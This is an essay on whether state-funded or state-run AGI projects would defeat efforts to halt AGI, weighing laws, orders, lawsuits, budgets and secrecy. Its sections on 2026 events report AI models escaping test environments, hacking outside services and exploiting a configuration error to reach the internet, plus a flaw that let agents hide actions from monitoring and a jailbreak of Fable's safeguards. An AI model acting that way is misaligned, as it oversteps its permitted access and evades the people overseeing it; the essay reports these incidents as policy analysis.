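# Government-funded AGI projects as an obstacle to preventing AGI

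## What a strategy to prevent AGI involves and whom it must stop

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. The largest AI companies are trying to build AGI, and some are also trying to build superintelligence. Some researchers and campaigners want to stop them, either permanently or until somebody knows how to build these systems safely. Allies and critics alike often reply that a government could shut down a handful of private companies, but nobody could shut down a project backed by a major government. Whether they are right depends a good deal on who is trying to stop the project.

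Neither "AGI" nor "superintelligence" is a precise term. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues in *Keep the Future Human* that "human-level AI", the usual gloss on AGI, leaves open which humans and which abilities. He instead looks for a combination of autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (breadth of task) and intelligence (competence at mental work), each at or above the level of top human performers. This definition is useful for drafting a ban because it leaves legal any system that lacks one of the three, such as one that is highly capable but narrow, or one that is general but needs human supervision. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines superintelligence in a standard way, as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

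A prevention strategy is a plan to keep anyone from building AGI or superintelligence, for a set time or indefinitely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed draft of one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI. The plan aims to prevent superintelligence, but it would halt development before anyone has AGI that could automate AI research, because such a system might lead to superintelligence within months or a few years.

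Advocates of a halt disagree about how long it should last. Some say "never build it" and others "not until it can be done safely". A contributor to the forum discussion *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* matches these positions to two campaign groups, Stop AI and PauseAI, and adds that the two are on the same side for now. Scher and colleagues describe a halt that could potentially last decades. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario offered as a recommendation and not a forecast, the American and Chinese governments act, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the project thinks people can slow superintelligence down but not prevent it altogether. The intended length matters when judging whether a state could defeat the halt. If a government needs fifteen years to get round a ban, a ten-year delay would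 still succeed even though a permanent prohibition would fail.

The main reason for wanting to prevent AGI is the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI reliably do what people intend. Scher and colleagues explain that an automated training process, rather than an engineer, sets the billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, that determine a modern AI's behaviour. Nobody can read from these weights how the system will act in a new situation, or adjust them by hand to give it a particular goal. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at everything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the alignment problem for two decades, adds in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* that humanity could not learn from a first failure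 with a superhuman system because nobody would survive it. Aguirre thinks even obedient AGI would concentrate power in very few hands and make war between great powers more likely.

Not all opponents of prevention think AI is harmless. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, an essay written when GPT-4 was the strongest model, argues that a moratorium would hurt safety because researchers could test their ideas only on weak models, and because progress might jump suddenly once the pause ended, giving great power to one or a few AIs. Researchers now have much stronger models to study, which somewhat weakens the first objection but not the second. Accelerationists, who want faster development, reject the premise of prevention, and Semafor reports that they dismissed the 2040 plan as "doomer" thinking. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead,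 hurt industry and financial markets, and open some paths to authoritarian abuse, though they think it would open fewer than the present course does.

### What a frontier project needs

Preventing AGI depends on its development requiring resources that are hard to hide. A frontier project, one that trains models at the edge of current ability, needs thousands of specialised chips, data centres to house them, electricity, skilled staff and a great deal of money. Aguirre estimated in early 2025 that the people and funds going into AI already equalled a dozen Manhattan Projects. The chips are the easiest of these resources to track. Only a handful of companies make them, so inspectors could count new ones where they are made. To find chips already sold, Scher and colleagues suggest that intelligence and police agencies combine supply records, power consumption data, informants and inspections.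 The limits on computing power that they propose, and the checks that go with them, depend on tracking chips in these ways.

Restricting some of these inputs would hinder a project more than restricting others. Money is the easiest for a determined backer to replace. Data centres are large and conspicuous, but participants in forum debates about a pause point out that one cluster of chips can do the work of another, and that a project with copies of its model in several places can continue after losing a building. They consider the machinery that makes the chips the real bottleneck. They disagree about staff. Some expect researchers in neighbouring fields to retrain and fill any gap, while others think very few people can do the leading work and that losing them would set a project back by years.

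Knowledge is the hardest thing to control. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* says that governments can control what happens within their borders, but that stopping the spread of software and techniques is much harder. Better algorithms also let a developer get more from the same chips. Scher and colleagues admit that this could weaken their scheme, and that the chip supply chain may become harder to control the longer an agreement takes. Physical inputs therefore make it possible to stop a project, but perhaps only for a time. How long depends on how fast the project's backer could build its own chip supply.

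### Degrees of state backing

"Government project" can mean anything from a government buying a product to it building a secret city for the work. The weakest tie is that of a customer, which evidently doesn't give the government control over the company. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the US military used Anthropic's model Claude for intelligence assessments and target identification in preparing strikes on Iran, after months of impasse between the company and the administration.

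A funder has somewhat more say, since it chooses which research to pay for. *Artificial General Intelligence*, Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues' white paper from a 2018 workshop, describes DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, as the largest government funder of AI research in the United States. It adds that Chinese observers could find this as worrying as Americans find Chinese military spending.

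A government can also direct work that it neither owns nor mostly pays for. According to the same white paper, the Chinese state has, at least on the surface, more influence over companies than people assume the American state has. One example is the AI Industry Alliance of 2018, led by a government-linked centre and backed by 240 technology companies, which had targets for new products and new firms. The paper also warns that outsiders tend to mistake such partnerships for a single government plan. State control of this kind, gained through contracts, orders, licences and security rules rather than ownership, is usually called soft nationalisation.

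The clear examples of outright state ownership come from fields other than AI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) contrasts AI, which private firms have mostly built, with nuclear weapons and space exploration, where the state took the lead. NASA's Apollo programme was a state project carried out in public and televised. The state ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, in secret. It employed some 120,000 people, and Harry Truman learned its purpose only when he became president. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, which would put the United States at or near the ownership end of the scale.

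It is plausible that an AGI project could be unstoppable if a government directs or owns the work, but not if the army merely buys the company's software. This is most plausible for secret projects, because people cannot withhold their labour or chips from a project they have never heard of.

### Who might do the stopping

Citizens and employees, the project's own government, and foreign governments all have some chance of stopping an AGI project. State backing changes each group's position differently, and arguments on this subject go wrong mostly by confusing one group's position with another's.

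Citizens and employees cannot order a project to stop, so they have to work through something it needs from them. A government project is harder for them to stop because the state either does not need what they can refuse or can compel them to provide it. *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race*, an early forum thread, collects ideas for applying pressure: persuade programmers to refuse unsafe work, make risky projects a public-relations disaster, or even patent every conceivable AGI design and withhold permission to use it. The person who proposed the patents also noted that a government that wanted AI for military power could read the filing and ignore the patent. Duettmann and colleagues are more hopeful about individuals, who are freer to act than agencies, and think that respected researchers who shun a reckless company could sway others. But they doubt that social pressure is strong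 enough when the stakes are this high, and they are unsure whether researchers outside the West could protest in this way at all.

A government can end an AGI project it owns with an order, whereas stopping a private company would take a law and probably a lawsuit. But the government may not want to end its own project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* raises the possibility that merging American efforts into one would make a pause at the crucial moment less likely, because if the country had centralised the work to beat China, slowing down would be politically harder, even with a bigger lead. This is conjecture, and people who follow the subject disagree about it. Some forum writers expect officials to press on for military reasons where companies would have paused. Others think a government near AGI might prefer an enforceable pause that preserved a slight lead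 over a race that could end in catastrophe.

State backing makes only a limited difference to a foreign government that wants to stop an AGI project, because it cannot give orders to a company abroad any more than to a ministry, and a private laboratory in California is already behind American borders, courts and armed forces. State backing adds resources to the project and raises the risk of retaliation, but it also provides a counterpart who can sign an agreement. Aguirre expects that major powers "will not sit idly by" while an adversary develops a technology that might bring a decisive advantage, meaning a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would let its members impose sanctions on countries outside it and, if necessary, disrupt their projects. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues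 on a Carnegie Endowment podcast that the United States, China and others should stop superintelligence together, which would involve each of them in stopping its own projects as well as foreign ones.

### The claim

The claim that state projects would defeat prevention seems to have no single originator. It appears in online arguments about pausing AI, and its sharpest versions rely on a comparison with Iran. In one exchange, a supporter of a pause argues that great powers are willing to interfere abroad over serious security matters, citing the American and Israeli effort against Iranian nuclear weapons. The reply is that Iran is not a superpower, and that a superpower would train its own experts, build its own chipmaking equipment and keep spare capacity. Another exchange considers private activists trying to stop a state project. The objection there is that a state ran Israel's campaign,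 while the activists would be amateurs facing a state far stronger than Iran.

Of these two similar objections, the one about amateurs is stronger. It is hard to deny that amateurs could not do to a superpower what Israel did to Iran, provided the superpower is really committed to AGI, though the activists' defender in that exchange questioned that commitment. It is much less obvious that other great powers would fail too. That depends on whether a superpower cut off from foreign suppliers could build its own chipmaking equipment soon enough to matter.

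The strongest version of the claim is that a major state can replace most of what outsiders might withhold from a project. It makes the laws that would bind a company, it can keep the work secret and punish those who disclose it, and it can meet force with force. On this view, it also will not stop voluntarily, because it fears that a rival will continue. The 2018 workshop reported general scepticism about persuading states to use less AI in their armed forces for this reason. A prevention strategy may therefore stop every company in the world and still fail because it cannot stop two or three governments.

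The claim that state projects are harder to stop than private ones needs different evidence from the claim that they are the main obstacle to preventing AGI. To test the first, one takes each means of stopping a company and asks whether it still works when a government backs the project, and for which of the three stoppers. The second requires comparing state projects with other obstacles. One is the number of possible developers. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if the United States and China both paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years. Neither estimate involves a state project. They also say that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist, which would be an obstacle even if every laboratory were private.

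In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky argues that even a handful of major governments could not prevent somebody else from building AGI within a few months or years, unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it. If he is right, winning over the major governments would not be enough, and their own projects are not the only obstacle. AGI also may not take the form of a state project. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* suggests that it may be more like "intelligence on tap", an ingredient that thousands of producers mix with their own tools and data, and that governments could keep their military secrets without controlling the whole industry. In that case, the first proposition might be true but apply to few cases.

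## Which tools that stop a company still work against a government

People trying to stop a company can use criminal law, administrative orders, lawsuits, pressure from investors and customers, or bad publicity. They have one more option against a government project, because a legislature can refuse to fund it. The events of 2026 show how some of these tools work on AI companies, but the best evidence on governments is older and mostly concerns other technologies.

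### The order that suspended Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, went to the general public, while Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer, went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) adds that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

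Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) had a script querying Fable about once a minute, and it lost access at 9:59 that evening, less than five hours after the letter arrived. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), another law firm's analysis, the government gave Anthropic roughly 90 minutes to comply.

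The directive was prompted by a report from Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code exploiting one. The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was. According to David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and the company refused (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government's letter to the company included no specific evidence that would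 let outsiders judge between them.

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, inform a company that it needs a licence when its product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. An "is informed" letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation needs. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that Commerce had often sent these letters to firms selling chips to China but had never sent one this broad.

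The law probably does not reach this far. Someone who sends Fable a question gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or source code, so Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to say that Anthropic has exported the model to that person. BIS had advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have that power. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order struck down.

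The suit came too late to have much effect on the suspension. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the controls on Mythos, on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and on 1 July Anthropic restored access to Fable. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity, and that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners that month at the government's request, without such an order.

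An administrative order can, within hours, stop a company from distributing a model, even on weak legal grounds. Preventing AGI would take more than this, because the letter did not forbid Anthropic from training a stronger model. It could have slowed research as a side effect by shutting out foreign staff, who Rozenshtein points out might be the people needed to fix the problem.

The same letter would achieve almost nothing against a government's own laboratory. It works by cutting off foreigners, and a secret laboratory that employs only citizens with security clearances and sells nothing abroad has none to cut off. The letter is backed by the threat of prosecution, but the prosecutors and the laboratory answer to the same president. The difficult case is when the president wants the project to continue and an agency under him thinks it is dangerous.

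From 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote civilian nuclear reactors and regulate their safety. Congress split it up in 1974, largely because critics did not trust one body to do both. A similar conflict is beginning in AI. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation assesses frontier models, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said that other departments had not reviewed the Fable order and were not required to. The center's staff can judge a company's model without much awkwardness, but if the administration were racing to build AGI itself, they would have to tell their superiors when that project was unsafe.

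The Fable order may even have made state projects more likely. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and took it as a reason for Europe to secure its own AI. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) thinks a reasonable country would draw this conclusion if it believed that frontier AI was decisive and America unreliable. He also says readers may take his plan for such a project as proof that the project could never work.

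### The pauses that companies chose

The training pauses of August and September 2026 look at first like evidence that somebody can stop a frontier lab. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services that Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) does not name. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had responded by pausing reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it held back its largest planned run until 28 August, while smaller runs resumed under stricter controls.

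The September pause was shorter and covered more. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It then set teams of AI agents to try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the pause lasted 11 days. In July, Anthropic had disclosed that its models broke into three organisations during misconfigured tests. At the end of August, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

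Nobody forced either company to pause. OpenAI decided what to pause and when to start again. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that, according to a White House official, the company volunteered its plan to delay the model. Anthropic had promised to pause if its models outgrew its ability to control them, but it withdrew that promise in February. The pauses show that a company will stop for a few weeks to repair something, but they are little evidence of whether it would stop for years because other people wanted it to.

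A state laboratory could pause for the same reasons, and its engineers would presumably be as wary as OpenAI's of losing control of a model. But outsiders might not learn about its problems the way they learn about OpenAI's. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. It also let two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, review its internal systems, and they found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. A classified project would be much less likely to warn its victims, because a warning would reveal that the project exists.

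Tools that easily stop one company may do almost nothing to stop the industry. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky argues that if a government ruined one AI company, the others would buy the chips it no longer needed, and that if the head of Google DeepMind tried to close it, he would lose his job to someone who wouldn't. He concludes that only a law that applies everywhere would help. The difference in how well these tools work against companies and governments is therefore smaller than it first appears.

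### What the statutes exempt

A statute could go further than the Fable letter and forbid training AGI at all. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)* says that such a law must name measurable warning signs, because a ban on "whatever could cause extinction" would take effect only after the extinction. Nuclear agreements, for example, refer to 8 kilograms of plutonium. Companies can treat a fine as a cost of doing business and work right up to the edge of the law, but the prospect of prison gives executives a strong reason to stay well within it.

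Existing frontier laws are weaker than this and mostly don't cover government work. Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so the exclusion covers private contractors as well as armies. The Act still applies to a system's civilian uses, so a company could not escape it by selling a copy to a defence ministry. But Article 2(8) also excludes research and development before a model reaches the market, and a secret project might never put its model on the market. Even where the Act applies to a public body, Article 99(8) lets each member state decide how far its authorities can be fined.

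California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a laboratory that sells nothing would be exempt from these. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful federal government activity, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows much the same model as amended.

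Even without these exemptions, the states could not shut down a federal project. A doctrine dating back to *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819) bars states from regulating the federal government's own operations unless Congress clearly permits it. This limit applies to the frontier laws of Illinois, California and New York. If the government hired a company to build the model instead of building it itself, the company would have less protection, because states can usually apply a general law to federal contractors as long as they do not single them out.

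China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI cover services offered to the public and exempt organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public. A state laboratory that kept its model to itself would therefore not need a military exemption.

A legislature can change these exemptions. In 1992 Congress attached a moratorium on nuclear tests to a spending bill, and President George H. W. Bush signed it although he opposed the restriction. The United States has not carried out a nuclear explosive test since. So a statute can stop even a weapons programme's most important activity when legislators care enough. But that law was easy to enforce because a nuclear explosion is easy to detect. A training run in a secure data centre looks from outside much like any other use of the same chips. A president can also undermine a criminal statute by declining to prosecute his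 own officials or by pardoning them.

### Suing a government

Lawsuits have so far cost AI companies money without stopping their work. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, the largest copyright settlement on record in the United States, to settle a claim that it had downloaded pirated books. It continued training models. Courts can order a company to stop an activity by issuing an injunction, but only to address a legal wrong, and building AGI is not currently one.

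Anyone suing the federal government has to get past sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue a government without its consent. Congress has consented to many kinds of suit. The Administrative Procedure Act allows people to challenge unlawful agency decisions, which is the natural route for a case like Legion LegalTech's, and the Federal Tort Claims Act allows claims for injury caused by negligent officials. But the Tort Claims Act has a broad exception for "discretionary functions", meaning decisions that involve a judgement of policy. In 1984 a judge awarded damages in ten of the test cases brought by people who had lived downwind of the Nevada nuclear tests. An appeals court overturned all ten awards in 1987 because the conduct of the tests was a matter of official discretion. Congress set up a compensation fund in 1990, long after the atmospheric tests had ended.

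Intellectual property law is even less useful. Patenting every AGI design, an idea raised in an early forum discussion, would not stop the US government. Under section 1498 of title 28 of the US Code, a patent or copyright owner can claim compensation when the government, or a contractor acting with its authorisation, uses the invention or work, but cannot get a court order to stop the use. If a federal laboratory had copied the books of the writers who sued Anthropic, they could have claimed only compensation.

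A claimant may also be unable to get the evidence needed to prove a case. Since *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the government has been able to withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security, and courts sometimes dismiss the case as a result. Some of the government's legal protection extends to companies. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that a manufacturer is generally not liable for a design defect in military equipment if it followed reasonably precise government specifications and warned of the dangers it knew about.

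Courts and police can sometimes act against a government project, however. In June 1989, agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided Rocky Flats, the Colorado plant where a contractor, Rockwell, made plutonium cores for American nuclear weapons. Rockwell pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million. Production stopped later that year and never resumed, though the end of the Cold War was a large part of the reason. This is probably the best evidence that ordinary law can reach a secret state project. The case required a private contractor that could be prosecuted, a pollution law that already applied to the plant, and a federal government willing to investigate its own weapons production.

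### Projects that need no customers

A frontier lab has to persuade investors that it will eventually make money. Leicht thinks that even companies near the frontier are struggling because second-best models have no clear business case, citing xAI's renting of its computing power to Anthropic. Customers also have some power over a lab, because if enough of them left, it would find it harder to raise money for its next model.

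A government can fund a project through taxes and borrowing, even if nobody would buy the result. Leicht says that once a country regards frontier AI as a strategic asset, "the economic logic stops mattering to some extent". The words "to some extent" are a reasonable qualification, because the government still has to find the money. He also expects any coalition of middle-sized powers that tried such a project to face pressure from Washington and impatient voters at home.

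State backing protects a company less than it protects a state laboratory. If the government is one customer among many, a boycott or a loss of confidence can still badly damage the company, and government contracts would have to grow a great deal to replace the lost money. A state that directs a company's work has more reason to rescue it, so activists who drive away investors might just give the state a larger share of the project.

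### How the Manhattan Project avoided scrutiny

Publicity depends on people knowing what to object to. The Manhattan Project shows that a democracy can keep this knowledge from its public and even from most of its legislature. The project cost about $2 billion, and for its first years the Army paid for it out of general wartime appropriations whose wording did not reveal its purpose. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, and two colleagues first briefed three leaders of the House of Representatives in February 1944. The three agreed to get the money approved without explaining it to other members. Senate leaders heard about the project in June.

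Harry Truman nearly found out about the atomic bomb project much earlier. In 1943, when he chaired a Senate committee on waste in war production, his investigators began asking about a huge plutonium plant being built in Washington State. Stimson telephoned to ask him to leave it alone, and Truman agreed. The Office of Censorship asked newspaper editors not to mention atomic energy, and most of the workers did not know what they were making. Tens of thousands of people could see that something enormous was going on at the sites, but they didn't know enough about the policy behind it to argue against it.

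This case is also a limited guide to AGI. The country was in a world war, and Congress had little desire to question the Army. Since the 1970s both houses have had intelligence committees that examine secret programmes and can object to their budgets, although the committees cannot easily tell the public why. AGI would also not come as a surprise the way the atomic bomb did, because people have been arguing about it for years. A government could probably hide its project's progress more easily than the project's existence.

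The Fable order gives a small modern comparison. Commerce did not publish its letter, but Bloomberg did on 16 June. Two days later, members of Congress questioned the order in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), relying on public accounts and conversations with experts. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the government now made major policy through private letters to individual companies. Legislators could respond within a week because Anthropic had announced the suspension the evening it happened and millions of people had noticed. A secret laboratory has no press office that would object publicly and no users who would notice a suspension.

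### When Congress cancels its own programmes

Congress has ended large American government projects by voting to cut their budgets, a tool that has no equivalent for a private company. In 1963 President Kennedy committed the government to helping industry build a supersonic airliner. Boeing won the contract, and the government paid most of the development cost. In March 1971, with close to $1 billion spent and the prototypes unfinished, the Senate voted 51 to 46 against further funding. The House had also refused it shortly before, although President Nixon wanted to continue. Opponents objected to the cost, the sonic booms, the noise around airports and possible damage to the upper atmosphere, and many doubted that airlines would make money from the aircraft.

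The Superconducting Super Collider was a particle accelerator being built in Texas, planned for a ring-shaped tunnel 54 miles long. Its estimated cost rose from $4.4 billion in 1987 to $11 billion or more in 1993. Congress cancelled it that October, after about $2 billion had been spent and about 14 miles of tunnel dug. Members were trying to reduce the deficit, and they complained of poor management and of foreign contributions that never came. President Clinton had supported the collider, so in both cases a legislature overruled a president who wanted the project.

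These projects might have been harder to stop if they had been security projects. The Soviet Union and an Anglo-French partnership had both flown supersonic airliners by early 1969, and supporters of the American airliner warned that the country would fall behind. The warning did not persuade enough senators, but America stood to lose a share of the aircraft market, which would not have frightened people the way a Chinese lead in AGI might.

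The space station is a better comparison for the collider because it competed for money in the same budget. In June 1993 the House kept the station alive by a single vote, and the next day it voted to end the collider. The Clinton administration then brought Russia into the station, partly to keep Russian rocket engineers from selling their skills to hostile states. A year later the station won by more than a hundred votes. The foreign-policy argument probably helped a good deal, though engineers had also redesigned the station to save money.

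A government project justified on security grounds can still be cancelled. Safeguard, a system for shooting down incoming nuclear missiles, cost around $6 billion, and the House voted to close it in October 1975, one day after it became fully operational. A treaty with the Soviet Union limited it to 100 interceptors, and Soviet missiles carrying several warheads each could have overwhelmed it. Members who voted against it could plausibly argue that closing it would not make the country less safe.

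I would not expect opponents to be able to use that argument against an AGI project that seemed to be working. In all three cancellations, legislators had come to doubt that the project was worth having, whereas people who want to prevent AGI mostly fear that it will be powerful. They would have to convince Congress that the project was too dangerous to finish even if a rival finished first, or that the rival had agreed to stop. Congress took nearly eight years to cancel the airliner after Kennedy announced it and more than six to cancel the collider after Reagan approved it, and a well-funded AGI project might not need that long to succeed.

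Nor does every country offer this option. China's National People's Congress has never rejected a government budget, so a Chinese AGI project would end in this way only if the party leadership had already decided against it. In a democracy like the United States, how well each tool works depends on how close the government is to the project:

| Tool | Private company | Company the state funds or buys from | Company the state directs | Open state project | Secret state project |
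|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal statute | Strong, if the law sets clear thresholds | Strong, except where military work is exempt | Weaker, since officials may decline to prosecute | Works if the legislature binds the government itself | Same, but breaches are hard to detect |
| Administrative order | Can work within hours | Can work within hours | Works if the directing officials agree | Works if it comes from the president, rarely if from a regulator | Same, and the regulator may not know of the project |
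| Lawsuit | Costs money, rarely stops the work | Much the same | Weaker, as contractors share some immunity | Weak, with occasional exceptions | Very weak, as evidence stays secret |
| Loss of investors and customers | Can stop a weak company | Can still do serious harm | Weak, as the state may step in | No effect | No effect |
| Publicity | Works through customers, staff and regulators | Much the same | Works partly through voters | Works through voters | Fails unless somebody leaks |
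| Vote to cut the budget | Does not apply | Ends the subsidy but not the company | Ends the contracts but not the company | Strong, though often slow | Works if enough legislators know what they are funding |

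## How far governments already fund and direct AGI work

Companies build nearly all of the most capable AI models. Zvi's *AI #195*, a newsletter from November 2026, lists new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba but none from a government laboratory. Governments currently influence AGI development mostly by buying from, funding and protecting companies. Most of the programmes they run themselves have other aims, and most of the state AGI projects that people argue about are still proposals.

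The position was similar in 2020, when McKenna Fitzgerald, Aaron Boddy and Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, surveyed AGI projects. They found 72 active projects in 37 countries, mostly in companies and universities, and few had military connections. The 2017 edition of the survey had listed the EU-funded Human Brain Project as one of the three largest, along with DeepMind and OpenAI. The Human Brain Project aimed to simulate the brain and ended in 2023 without coming close to AGI. Both surveys relied on public information, so they would have missed any secret programme. Most of the projects they counted were far too small to compete at today's costs.

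### American programmes

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" in the first recommendation of its 2024 report, as Hyperdimensional's *questions unasked and unanswered* notes.

The proposal was looser than the government laboratory its name suggests, with the state funding the race and companies presumably doing most of the building. According to MeriTalk, the commission wanted the executive branch to have broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI a "DX rating", the highest priority in American defence procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill rated orders before any others.

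Congress has not set up such a programme, but its defence act of December 2025 required the Pentagon to form a committee to study AGI.

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. People have compared it to the Manhattan Project too, but its purpose is different. Zhang's (2026) *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* explains that the Department of Energy runs it to double the productivity of American science within a decade. It links the department's supercomputers, laboratories and data so that researchers can use AI on problems such as fusion power. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* reports that the mission received more than 5,000 proposals in its first year and started 297 projects. Its director, Darío Gil, and the heads of two national laboratories declined to judge its success by any single breakthrough, whereas an AGI project could be judged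 by whether it built AGI.

Genesis also depends on the companies it would have to compete with if it were an AGI project. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that industry has promised $2.5 billion in computing power, access to models and similar help. About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion. But both chambers of Congress rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office in the 2027 budget. A Senate draft would allow at most about $468 million for work related to Genesis. Gil says a lack of money is limiting the programme.

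Private companies are spending far more. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026. At that rate, they would spend the Senate's $468 million in about six hours. The comparison is rough because much of the companies' money pays for ordinary cloud services, and the $5 billion from the agencies may cover more than one year. Even so, the Department of Energy's Office of Science, which runs ten national laboratories, received only $8.4 billion, according to *2026 Futurist Awards Spotlight DOE's Genesis Mission*. For a government laboratory to match the companies, Congress would have to increase this spending many times over.

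The administration's vocabulary makes it easy to overestimate what the government is building. On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*. Nine days later, the Department of Energy published *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), but those awards support AI tools for scientists. Graham (2026), in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, puts the larger grants in that round at $159 million, which would not pay for a frontier laboratory.

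Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it, and its other leaders come from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office. It will not work as a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. It has 120 days to write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the government's proper role. Under its charter, it must also review how agencies learn about breaches and other incidents, and recommend better responses under existing powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*.

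The Force could still make prevention harder. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports that Trump told it to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", and that Clayton says not being first would increase the risks from adversaries. An official who believes this has a reason to oppose a halt, even if he never runs a laboratory.

A few days before the announcement, leading AI companies had signed a White House accord. Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton* describes it as voluntary and says it would in effect let the companies police themselves. The accord therefore gives the government little control over their work.

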